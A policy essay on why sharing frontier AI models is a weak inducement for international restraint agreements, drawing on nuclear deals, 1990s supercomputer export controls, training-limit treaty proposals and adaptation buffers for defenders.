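There is good evidence that benchmark scores overstate what people can do with a free model. According to Cloutier and colleagues, nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, although it nearly matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests. But they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can actually do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue. The gap in usefulness has therefore narrowed.

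Other suppliers can also sell support. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that China is repeating the strategy of the telecoms company Huawei, with Chinese companies giving away model weights, selling the products and services around them and profiting from the resulting dependence. An AFP report carried by SpaceDaily puts Chinese open models' share of global use at 1.2 per cent in late 2024 and nearly 30 per cent in August 2025. The figures come from the developers' platform OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, so they may be a poor guide to use by governments.

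The United States has a programme to export AI technology, from data centres to applications. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, urged the government and American companies to use a "narrow window" to establish American systems abroad while countries were making their basic technology choices. A country that has trained its staff on American systems and built its services around them would find it expensive to switch, whatever open-weight developers published. But the programme was still in its inception phase in August 2026, a year after it was announced, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026).

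Recipients may resist this kind of attachment because, as Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) warn in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, "sharing" can amount to dependency. They cite disappointing precedents, including in global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic material for research but usually haven't received the promised benefits, such as pandemic-related products.

The free model may even be the more reliable option. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington decides which NATO allies may use the most cyber-capable models. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute without American review, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. It had reversed that decision by 11 October,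 according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The British institute wanted the models for safety testing, so this was not a dispute about sharing benefits. But if a close ally's access can change twice in a few weeks, a less favoured country has reason to discount a ten-year promise. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports a prediction that the former official Saif Khan made in June, after the American government had blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. He expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least at the margin. Support and integration can therefore keep an offer valuable for longer, but only if the recipient expects the leader to continue providing them.

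### The shortage of computing power

A new open-weight model does little for a country that can't run it. Dennis and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that it cost about $18 to send a million tokens to a leading closed model and get a million back. That was 9 per cent of monthly income per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. A free model avoids the developer's fee but not the running costs. About a third of the world's people also lacked reliable internet access.

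Computing power could remain valuable to such a country for years, but the model offered with it adds little, because the same machines could run an open-weight one. The objection is also weaker for larger developing countries. In India, for example, open-source models are central to IndiaAI, the government's programme for building AI applications.

The countries with the least computing power are probably also the least able to build dangerous AI. A leader may want their votes or their help in pursuing criminals, but it would gain little from their restraint in developing AI. The states whose restraint matters most can generally run the free alternative.

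### Habit, reputation and shared fear

A government may keep a promise even after the benefit that secured it has lost its value. When it joins an agreement, it may pass laws and set up a regulator, and its companies then adapt to the rules. Undoing this takes effort, and a government that breaks one agreement may get worse terms in the next. Both factors probably helped the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty last.

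The laws, agencies and habits that keep members in an agreement take time to develop. Few parliaments could pass a law on AI within four months, let alone build an agency whose officials would defend it. Something else has to keep members in the agreement for the first year or two, when habit is weakest. A model handed over at the signing would have lost its advantage long before that period ended.

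States might also comply because they fear AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats reducing risk as the main motive for a treaty and sharing benefits as an extra incentive. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) similarly assumes that governments willing to negotiate limits would be convinced of the danger, though it allows that this conviction may be weaker than the fear of nuclear war. A frightened government would not leave just because its free model had improved. But the benefits are meant to attract governments that are not frightened enough to join without them, and those members are the most likely to lose interest.

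### Penalties other than losing the model

The weakest part of the wasting-inducement argument is its claim that the main penalty is losing the model, because a leader can attach other penalties to leaving. Under *Chips for Peace*, an expelled state would also lose access to frontier chips. The Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) centres on the same penalty. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that had failed to meet international safeguards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a proposal by Trager and others for an organisation that would certify states only if they restricted trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A state that left would therefore lose customers as well as suppliers.

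The threat of losing chips should last much longer than the threat of losing a model, because open-weight developers can match a model in months and an advanced chip industry takes longer to build. But it would not last for ever. O'Keefe notes that China is trying to build an independent chip industry and may offer technological aid with fewer conditions. CNAS warned that large American sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China would make it easier for China to export its own chips.

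A leader must also be willing to carry out the threat. Cutting off an ally's chips would hurt American companies and the alliance, and the ally knows this. Dennis and colleagues add that powerful states could use benefit sharing to coerce weaker ones, which would discourage governments that joined to gain independence. Other penalties can enforce a bargain, but the shared model then contributes little to it.

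### Obsolescing bargains and broken commitments

*Sovereignty at Bay* (Raymond Vernon, 1971) described a similar problem in foreign investment, which became known as the obsolescing bargain. A government that wants a copper mine offers a foreign company generous terms, because only the company has the money and skill to build it. The company can't move the mine once it is built, and local people gradually learn to run it. The government then needs the company less, so it raises taxes or takes over the mine.

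A leader that hands over model weights is in the same position as the company, but may lose its leverage within months. Vernon's theory has worked less well in manufacturing, where Stephen Kobrin found in 1987 that foreign manufacturers did not generally lose bargaining power over time. Governments have more reason to keep a company that continues to bring new technology, and a continuing offer of new models relies on the same incentive.

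Two political scientists explain why the parties can't solve the problem simply by promising to behave. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) considers a rising state that would like to promise a declining one not to exploit its future strength. Both would be better off if it kept the promise, but it will have no reason to once it is stronger, so the declining state may attack before then. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that peaceful bargains can break down when power shifts quickly by more than the total gain from cooperating.

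Their subject is war, but the logic also applies to leaving an agreement. In the earlier example, the recipient might sincerely promise ten years of restraint in return for one frontier model. The leader can foresee that nothing will enforce the promise after four months, so it should offer only what a few months of restraint is worth. The two sides then lose a longer agreement that both might have preferred.

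The leader may also struggle to make credible promises. Justen worries that a state far ahead in AI might become so rich and well defended that it could break almost any agreement with little harm to itself. Governments that expected this might refuse deals they would otherwise want. He also notes that a promise to supply a benefit must be more credible if the supplier can easily withdraw the benefit, as it can with access through a service.

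These two dangers arise in different circumstances. If open-weight models stay a few months behind the leader, recipients will soon lose interest in any particular model. If the leader pulls far ahead, its models will remain worth having, but other states will have less reason to believe it will keep supplying them.

### What reactors could and couldn't buy

A nuclear reactor keeps its value when a better design appears elsewhere, because it still produces as much electricity. A modern reactor can run for sixty years, and its operators have to refuel it every year or two. The owner could look for another supplier of fuel and parts, but that is harder than downloading another AI model. Both the benefit of the reactor and the penalty for losing the supplier therefore last about as long as the restraint the bargain requires.

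Even so, a durable inducement can fail. In 1994 North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium, a plant for extracting it, and two larger reactors under construction. That October it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States and promised to freeze and eventually dismantle all of them. The United States promised to arrange the supply of two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making bomb material, with a target date of 2003. Until the first was running, North Korea would receive up to 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. The two governments also agreed to move towards normal relations.

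They ordered the steps so that neither side had to trust the other with everything at once. North Korea had to satisfy inspectors about its past nuclear work before it received the main nuclear components of the new reactors. It would finish dismantling its old plants only when the new reactors were complete.

The freeze lasted eight years. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon, North Korea extracted no plutonium there, and it never finished the two larger reactors. But the replacement project fell far behind schedule, and workers poured the first concrete only in August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea was acquiring centrifuge technology from A. Q. Khan, which gave it another route to a bomb.

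In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment programme, which it later denied. The oil shipments stopped after November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, and tested a bomb in October 2006.

North Korea had not found a free substitute for the reactors, so a loss in their value doesn't explain why the deal collapsed. Neither government trusted the other to deliver, and each had some reason not to. The oil did work as a renewable benefit, but the freeze ended within weeks after deliveries stopped. A leader that offered a steady supply of new AI models would face the same risk whenever it suspended deliveries.

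The United States has also tried to persuade friendly countries to give up enrichment and reprocessing. Volpe's *Atomic Inducements* (2017) reports that the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan accepted this condition in their nuclear agreements, but that Washington had trouble persuading Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. American suppliers had lost ground to French and Russian competitors, and were likely to lose more to Chinese ones. These competitors attached fewer conditions, so in the nuclear market too, the alternatives to the American offer had improved, though over decades.

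Volpe recommends offering countries packages of political, economic and military help to end such programmes. He thinks these are likely to succeed only before a country has built so much capability that stopping would mean a large loss, so he sees more hope for Saudi Arabia or Jordan than for Japan or South Korea. He also warns that a government might start a programme in order to be rewarded for stopping it, a moral hazard that Justen also sees in AI.

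An early offer should work better in AI as well if the leader wants to stop a country from training its own frontier models, but it would do less to preserve the value of access to the leader's models. Japan's learning to enrich uranium did not enable Saudi Arabia to do the same, whereas Saudi Arabia can download a Chinese model the day its weights are released, even if it has never had an AI programme to bargain away.

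## Agreements that could survive a short lead

An agreement meant to last ten years can't rest on a model that outperforms the free alternatives for only four to eight months. Governments have at least five ways to design an agreement that avoids this problem, but no design does well on all three of the criteria that an ideal one would meet: the benefit keeps its value, supplying it doesn't spread dangerous capability, and few parties have to cooperate.

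| Design | Does the benefit keep its value? | Does it spread danger? | Who has to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing supply of near-frontier models | yes, while the leader stays ahead and keeps updating | little, through a guarded service | the leader's government and AI companies |
| Computing power, electricity, money or a say in decisions | mostly, for years or decades | chips do, money and votes hardly | the leader, its chip makers and its legislature |
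| Agreement among suppliers | yes, while all of them keep to it | no, it delays the spread | every developer near the frontier, including China's |
| Limits that move or expire | only if the benefit would last anyway | yes, whenever a limit rises or lapses | the parties, who have to agree on revisions |
| Limits on training and research | yes, because free models would almost stop improving | no, it slows the spread | the United States, China and eventually nearly every state |

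### A continuing supply of models

A leader that keeps replacing the model it offers with newer versions gives recipients a reason to stay in the agreement, as long as each update arrives before an open-weight model catches up. Sharing the model adds little danger if recipients use it through a service with safeguards.

Recipients may resent terms that keep them behind the leader. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI computing power and put the United Arab Emirates, India and Singapore in the second. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, they objected to the idea of staying at least a generation behind the frontier. The Trump administration later withdrew the framework, but an agreement that promised models two months behind the leader's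 would impose a milder version of the same condition by treaty.

Recipients also have to believe that the supply will continue. Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists escrow as one way to reassure them. In escrow, a third party holds something valuable until both sides have kept their promises. A leader might deposit several years of a partner's running costs, which the partner could claim if the service stopped without good cause. The leader would still need its companies to cooperate, since they own the models and may prefer to sell access at full price.

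### Computing power, electricity, money and votes

Some benefits become more valuable when free models improve. A country with a good open-weight model has more use for chips and electricity to run it, and for staff who can put it to work. Chips lose value, but comparatively slowly. If their price performance keeps doubling every two years, a data centre built four years from now will do four times as much for the same money as one built today. A power station can last for decades.

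Chips are the riskiest of these benefits because they can run any downloaded model, including one with its safeguards removed. They can also be hard to get back. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, describes how Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers in the 1990s by evading American licence rules. It installed them at Sarov, where Soviet scientists had designed their hydrogen bomb. The United States demanded them back, but after two years of negotiation Russia only moved them to a new commercial computing centre in the same town. A leader can avoid this by keeping the data centre on its own territory and reserving part of it for the recipient, though the recipient then depends on the leader's goodwill again.

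Pax Silica, an American initiative that began in December 2025 with eleven signatories, combines several of these lasting goods. It covers minerals, energy, chip manufacturing, computing and networks. Australia contributes minerals, Japan and South Korea make chips, and the United Arab Emirates and Qatar have energy and capital. A new open-weight model would barely reduce the value of any of these contributions. But the initiative aims to compete with China over supply chains, and members don't promise restraint in return for what they get. The Atlantic Council wants the United States to offer partners more, including help with processing their own minerals and joint training for power-plant operators and chip engineers.

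Sharing money does not spread dangerous knowledge. Justen suggests paying other governments, or their citizens, a percentage of the profits from an index of companies that gain from AI. If the index consists of AI developers and free models force them to cut their prices, the payments could shrink along with the value of access to their models. A share of general tax revenue would be safer, because the leader's economy gains from cheap AI whoever supplies it. Either way, a later legislature could stop the payments. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that AI's current path could exclude billions of people from its benefits. Money or electricity would probably reach more of them than a discount on a frontier model.

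The leader can also give other governments a say in its decisions. It might let them add tests that new models have to pass, or consult them before it deploys a system. Justen calls the stronger forms "power-sharing", because they change the balance between the two sides, and thinks China might not give up its own most advanced work for anything less. A say in the leader's decisions is worth more as its lead grows, so it could still attract partners who had begun to doubt the leader's other promises. It would be worth little if everyone could download a similar model.

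### Agreements among suppliers

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began partly as an attempt to stop exporters from undercutting one another. India's nuclear test of May 1974 used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporters were then competing for customers by offering more sensitive equipment, so a supplier that insisted on strict terms could expect to lose the sale. West Germany agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing plants along with reactors, and France planned to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan.

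Seven suppliers began meeting in London in 1975. They included the Soviet Union and France, even though France had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By 1978 fifteen states had agreed on common guidelines, which each government applied through its own export laws. France gave up both of its sales after heavy American pressure, but West Germany went ahead with the Brazilian deal. The group did not end undercutting, but it gave the stricter exporters a common standard to hold the others to.

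Western governments tried something similar with computers. CoCom, a committee that restricted exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994, let any member block another's sale. In 1984 the United States and Japan, then the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. Even two partners found this difficult. In 1993 the United States raised its limit without Japan's agreement, and Japan protested and raised its own by less. McLoughlin and Fergusson add that the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, gives members no veto and does not bar them from selling what another member has refused to sell.

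An AI version would have to cover published weights, because a developer that publishes them supplies everyone, whereas a nuclear exporter can choose its buyers. China's open-weight developers would have to keep the weights of any model above an agreed danger level private, or at least delay publication while defenders prepared. They would also have to accept common tests for deciding which models were dangerous. Z.ai voluntarily delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, so delay is conceivable, and China's draft export rules could give Beijing the legal means to enforce a longer one. But open releases have won these companies users all over the world, so Beijing would presumably want something in return, most obviously American chips. American open-weight developers would also have to accept the same limits.

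An agreement could gain considerable time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States stopped advancing alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Falling training costs would bring more developers within reach of the danger level each year, so the agreement would need more and more members, and a single company that stayed outside could undo it.

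Recipients would have good reason to object, since the leader's closed models would keep their value only because the suppliers had taken away the free alternative. Developing countries complained that the nuclear exporters had in effect rewritten the treaty's promise of peaceful technology without consulting them, and a government that runs its hospitals on a Chinese open-weight model could make a similar complaint. Suppliers might partly address the objection by restricting only models above the danger level and giving recipients a say in setting that level. They could also promise to publish each delayed model on a fixed date, though the defences might not be ready by then.

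### Supercomputer limits that kept rising

An agreement can also allow for its terms becoming out of date. The United States had to revise its limits on computer exports repeatedly in the 1990s as ordinary computers improved. It measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and required a licence to export computers above a certain speed. Officials worried that foreign governments would use fast computers to design nuclear weapons, aircraft and submarines. From 1996 they sorted countries into four tiers, with China, Russia, India and Pakistan in the third.

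| Year of change | Limit for civilian buyers in the third tier (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992, before the tiers | 195 | 195 |
| 1994, before the tiers | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Between 1996 and 2002 the civilian limit rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the last increase followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip. One Itanium could perform 6,500 MTOPS, which was the 1999 limit for a whole computer sold without a licence to a military buyer in China. By 2004 most new desktop computers could perform 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

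The case for raising the limits rested on a test of "controllability". *Building on the Basics*, a study that Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart wrote for the American government in 1995, compared the difficulty of tracking a computer with what government and industry were willing to pay to track it. Controllability depended on the computer's power, its size, how easily the owner could upgrade it, how many had been sold, whether the makers sold through resellers, and the price of the cheapest version. The study assumed that control failed after about two years on open sale, when owners began to replace their machines and the makers lost track of the old ones. It concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997.

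*Export Controls* (1998), by Congress's auditor, GAO, found no empirical evidence for these conclusions. The study behind them had not estimated what control would cost, and its estimates of how many machines would be too many to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. GAO also found that countries such as China couldn't readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. American companies dominated the market, so their sales had helped create the wide availability that officials then cited as a reason to permit more sales.

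The limits also followed availability instead of danger. Johnson (2000) pointed out in Senate testimony, *Export Controls*, that engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter, a new combat aircraft, on computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, and that military buyers in Russia and China could by then import such computers without a licence. The administration accepted that computers in the newly permitted range had significant military uses and that it would have controlled them if they had been scarcer. In the terms used earlier for AI, officials raised the limit along with O, the freely available level, even after O had passed D, the danger level.

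Revising the limits was also slow. The Federal Register's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) promised routine reviews, but the law gave Congress about six months to consider some of the changes. The government announced a limit of 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers in July 1999, and it took effect on 23 January 2000. Nine days later the president announced that it would rise to 12,500. Officials eventually had to replace the performance measure too. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives the growth of clusters as one reason, since buyers could link ordinary computers to do a supercomputer's work.

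Published model weights do even worse on the controllability test. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), in *High-Performance Computing*, found ordinary microchips hard to control because makers produced them in volumes of 100,000 or more and a suitcase could hold hundreds. But a buyer who assembled such chips into a large machine still lacked the system software, which had taken Intel hundreds of person-years to develop. Someone who downloads an open-weight model lacks no comparable component, so the model is uncontrollable from the day of its release.

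An AI agreement could still use moving limits for models that remain private. Members might restrict access to any model that exceeds the best open-weight one by more than a set margin, and recalculate the limit every three months. They would then avoid enforcing rules that no longer protected anyone. But this would repeat the mistake of the 1990s by permitting a dangerous model as soon as an equally dangerous one became freely available. Members would need to assess D separately and agree in advance on what each would do for defence once O had passed D.

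### The Iran deal's expiry dates

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers had fixed expiry dates. Iran agreed to run no more than 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges at its main plant for ten years. For fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. Inspectors would monitor its centrifuge production for twenty years and its uranium concentrate for twenty-five. In return the other governments lifted many of their sanctions. American officials estimated that the limits increased the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

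Critics of the Iran nuclear deal said Iran could wait for the limits on enrichment to expire and then build a large enrichment industry with the world's permission. Supporters replied that Iran would never have accepted permanent limits, and that inspections and Iran's promise under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build a bomb would outlast the temporary limits. Events never settled the argument, because the United States left the deal in 2018, long before the enrichment limits were due to expire, and Iran began to exceed them the next year. Expiry dates may make an agreement easier to sign, but they don't stop a partner from leaving early.

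The order of the expiry dates in the Iran nuclear deal is still a useful model, because the limits on Iran's nuclear activity were due to end before the monitoring. An AI agreement could likewise let restrictions on access lapse after a year while keeping longer promises about how governments use AI, report attacks and help one another's investigators. Fixed dates suit AI less well than they suited centrifuges, because one open-weight release can make a restriction pointless overnight. It would be better to end a restriction when independent testers find that an open-weight model has matched the restricted one.

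### Limiting training and research

A more radical design would slow the fall in cost. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, propose a treaty to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) until it can be done safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require official approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would rule out another model trained on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

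The treaty has a different purpose, but it would preserve the value of an offer of access. Free models would almost stop improving. Today's best closed models took far more computing to train than the new limit allows, so they would keep their lead for as long as the treaty held and nobody stole or published their weights.

A limit on computing alone would soon fail. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a run of 10^22 operations will achieve in just over four years what takes 10^24 now. At 20-fold a year, MIRI's central estimate of the catch-up rate, that would take about eighteen months. A single discovery can also cut the computing needed suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced it by a factor of 7.2. They conclude that the treaty has to ban research that would make general AI more capable, because otherwise ordinary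 home computers would eventually become dangerous.

Verification would be a huge task. Anyone whose chips exceed the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. Toner thinks chip controls could limit the number of giant clusters but are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement, and MIRI's limit is not far above that. Governments would first have to find the chips that companies already own, using sales records, electricity consumption and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then need ongoing physical access to check what the chips were doing. Governments would also have to watch and interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do the banned research.

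American officials struggled with the much smaller job of inspecting computers that companies had exported. In January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, and China had refused them access to some advanced machines. GAO had already found that inspections could confirm where a computer was but not how its owner used it.

The United States and China would have to lead the agreement, and nearly every other state would eventually have to join. Those that refused could face sanctions, or stronger action if they tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist and that the United States would give up its lead. They also admit that authoritarian governments might abuse the controls, though they think an unrestricted race carries a greater risk of tyranny. A government might accept all this if it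 feared human extinction, but not merely to make its offer of AI access last longer.

### Adaptation buffers

The other designs mostly buy time, so their value depends on what people do with it. In Toner's account, an adaptation buffer begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI. It ends when models with that capability become widely available. Since it can begin before any model has the capability, it can be longer than the lag:

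buffer = warning before the first closed model + lag.

With six months' warning, the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured in hacking would give defenders ten to thirteen months.

The formula also gives the two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the open release of a new capability, which Toner supports as long as nobody expects the delay to last indefinitely. Governments and companies can also get better at forecasting. She praises developers' tests of how much their models help people make biological weapons. When OpenAI wrote in a 2025 safety report that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in making known biological threats, she took this as a sign that the buffer for that danger had already begun.

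Much of the work to be done during a buffer doesn't require AI. For cybersecurity, she suggests teaching the operators of power grids and other essential services what to expect, putting the best models into widely used defensive software, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, her list includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring, and developing drugs that work against many viruses. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these suggestions as a sketch.

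Bernardi and colleagues sort such measures into avoidance, defence and remedy, according to when they interrupt the harm. If a terrorist group might use AI to attack a power grid, governments can practise avoidance by making the attempt less likely, through better detection and agreements to prosecute attackers. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example because engineers have already used AI to find and repair the grid's flaws. Remedy limits the damage afterwards, for example through backup power at hospitals and grid operators who have practised restarting the system. Remedies deserve more attention where the lag is short, because a backup generator works just as well however capable the attacker's model was.

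They also describe a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures whether it worked. They define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. The cycle can stall even when experts know what to do, because institutions lack money and staff or countries don't coordinate.

### Early access for partner states

A leader could offer early defensive access as the benefit in a bargain. It would give partner governments its most capable hacking model some months before an open-weight equivalent was likely, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own networks. The repairs would last even though the model would soon lose its value, and in this respect early access suits a short lead better than any other offer of a model.

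Giving partners access to the model carries some danger, because every additional user might leak or misuse it. A leader could reduce the risk by keeping the model on its servers and admitting only vetted teams. The leader would need cooperation from the developer and from software makers, who have to write most of the repairs. The leader also benefits, since attackers can reach its companies through a partner's weak networks.

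Partners have to receive access in time, which governments have not always managed. Bernardi and colleagues recommended in 2024 that national AI safety institutes work together to test models before release. They cited a report that the British institute had not received early access, partly because it was difficult to coordinate with several countries' institutes. In 2026 the US government was still deciding its allies' access case by case. An agreement could replace these decisions with a fixed rule, for example that every partner gets access on the same day as the leader's own defenders.

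### What defenders did with the time in 2026

The best test so far is the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, which gave defenders a head start of a little under five months. They found more than 10,000 flaws, which is impressive, but that count is weak evidence of how many of the repairs reached users.

In Epoch AI's test, GLM-5.3 built exploits for Firefox flaws that the browser's makers had already fixed. Users were still exposed until they received the fixes, and attackers could use the published fixes to locate the flaws. Defenders therefore seem to have used the lead better for finding flaws than for getting fixes installed. They might do better to use the next lead to speed up delivery, which needs staff and testing equipment more than a stronger model.

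Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought a few weeks might be enough. That may still have been true for some software, since a browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital or a water company may take months to replace old equipment.

### When months are too few

Scher and colleagues doubt that adaptation can be enough. They expect AI to help create at least one technology, possibly biological weapons, that makes attack cheap and defence nearly impossible. Even where defenders could eventually win, as they might in software, attackers may get capable models before anyone has secured the most important systems. Bernardi and colleagues, who favour adaptation, note that governments took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood.

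Toner concedes much of this. She wouldn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrived within a few years, during economic and political upheaval. She still prefers adaptation to permanent denial. She has found that many people who call for nonproliferation would settle for delaying open releases by a year or two, which is close to her own position.

The disagreement is narrower for any particular defence, because one can compare the time it needs with the time available. A six-month lag may be enough to repair a browser, but a country that needs three years to build a vaccine factory would have to start two and a half years before the first closed model became dangerous. A government can't count on that much warning, so it would have to pay for defences this slow before anyone could say when the threat would arrive.
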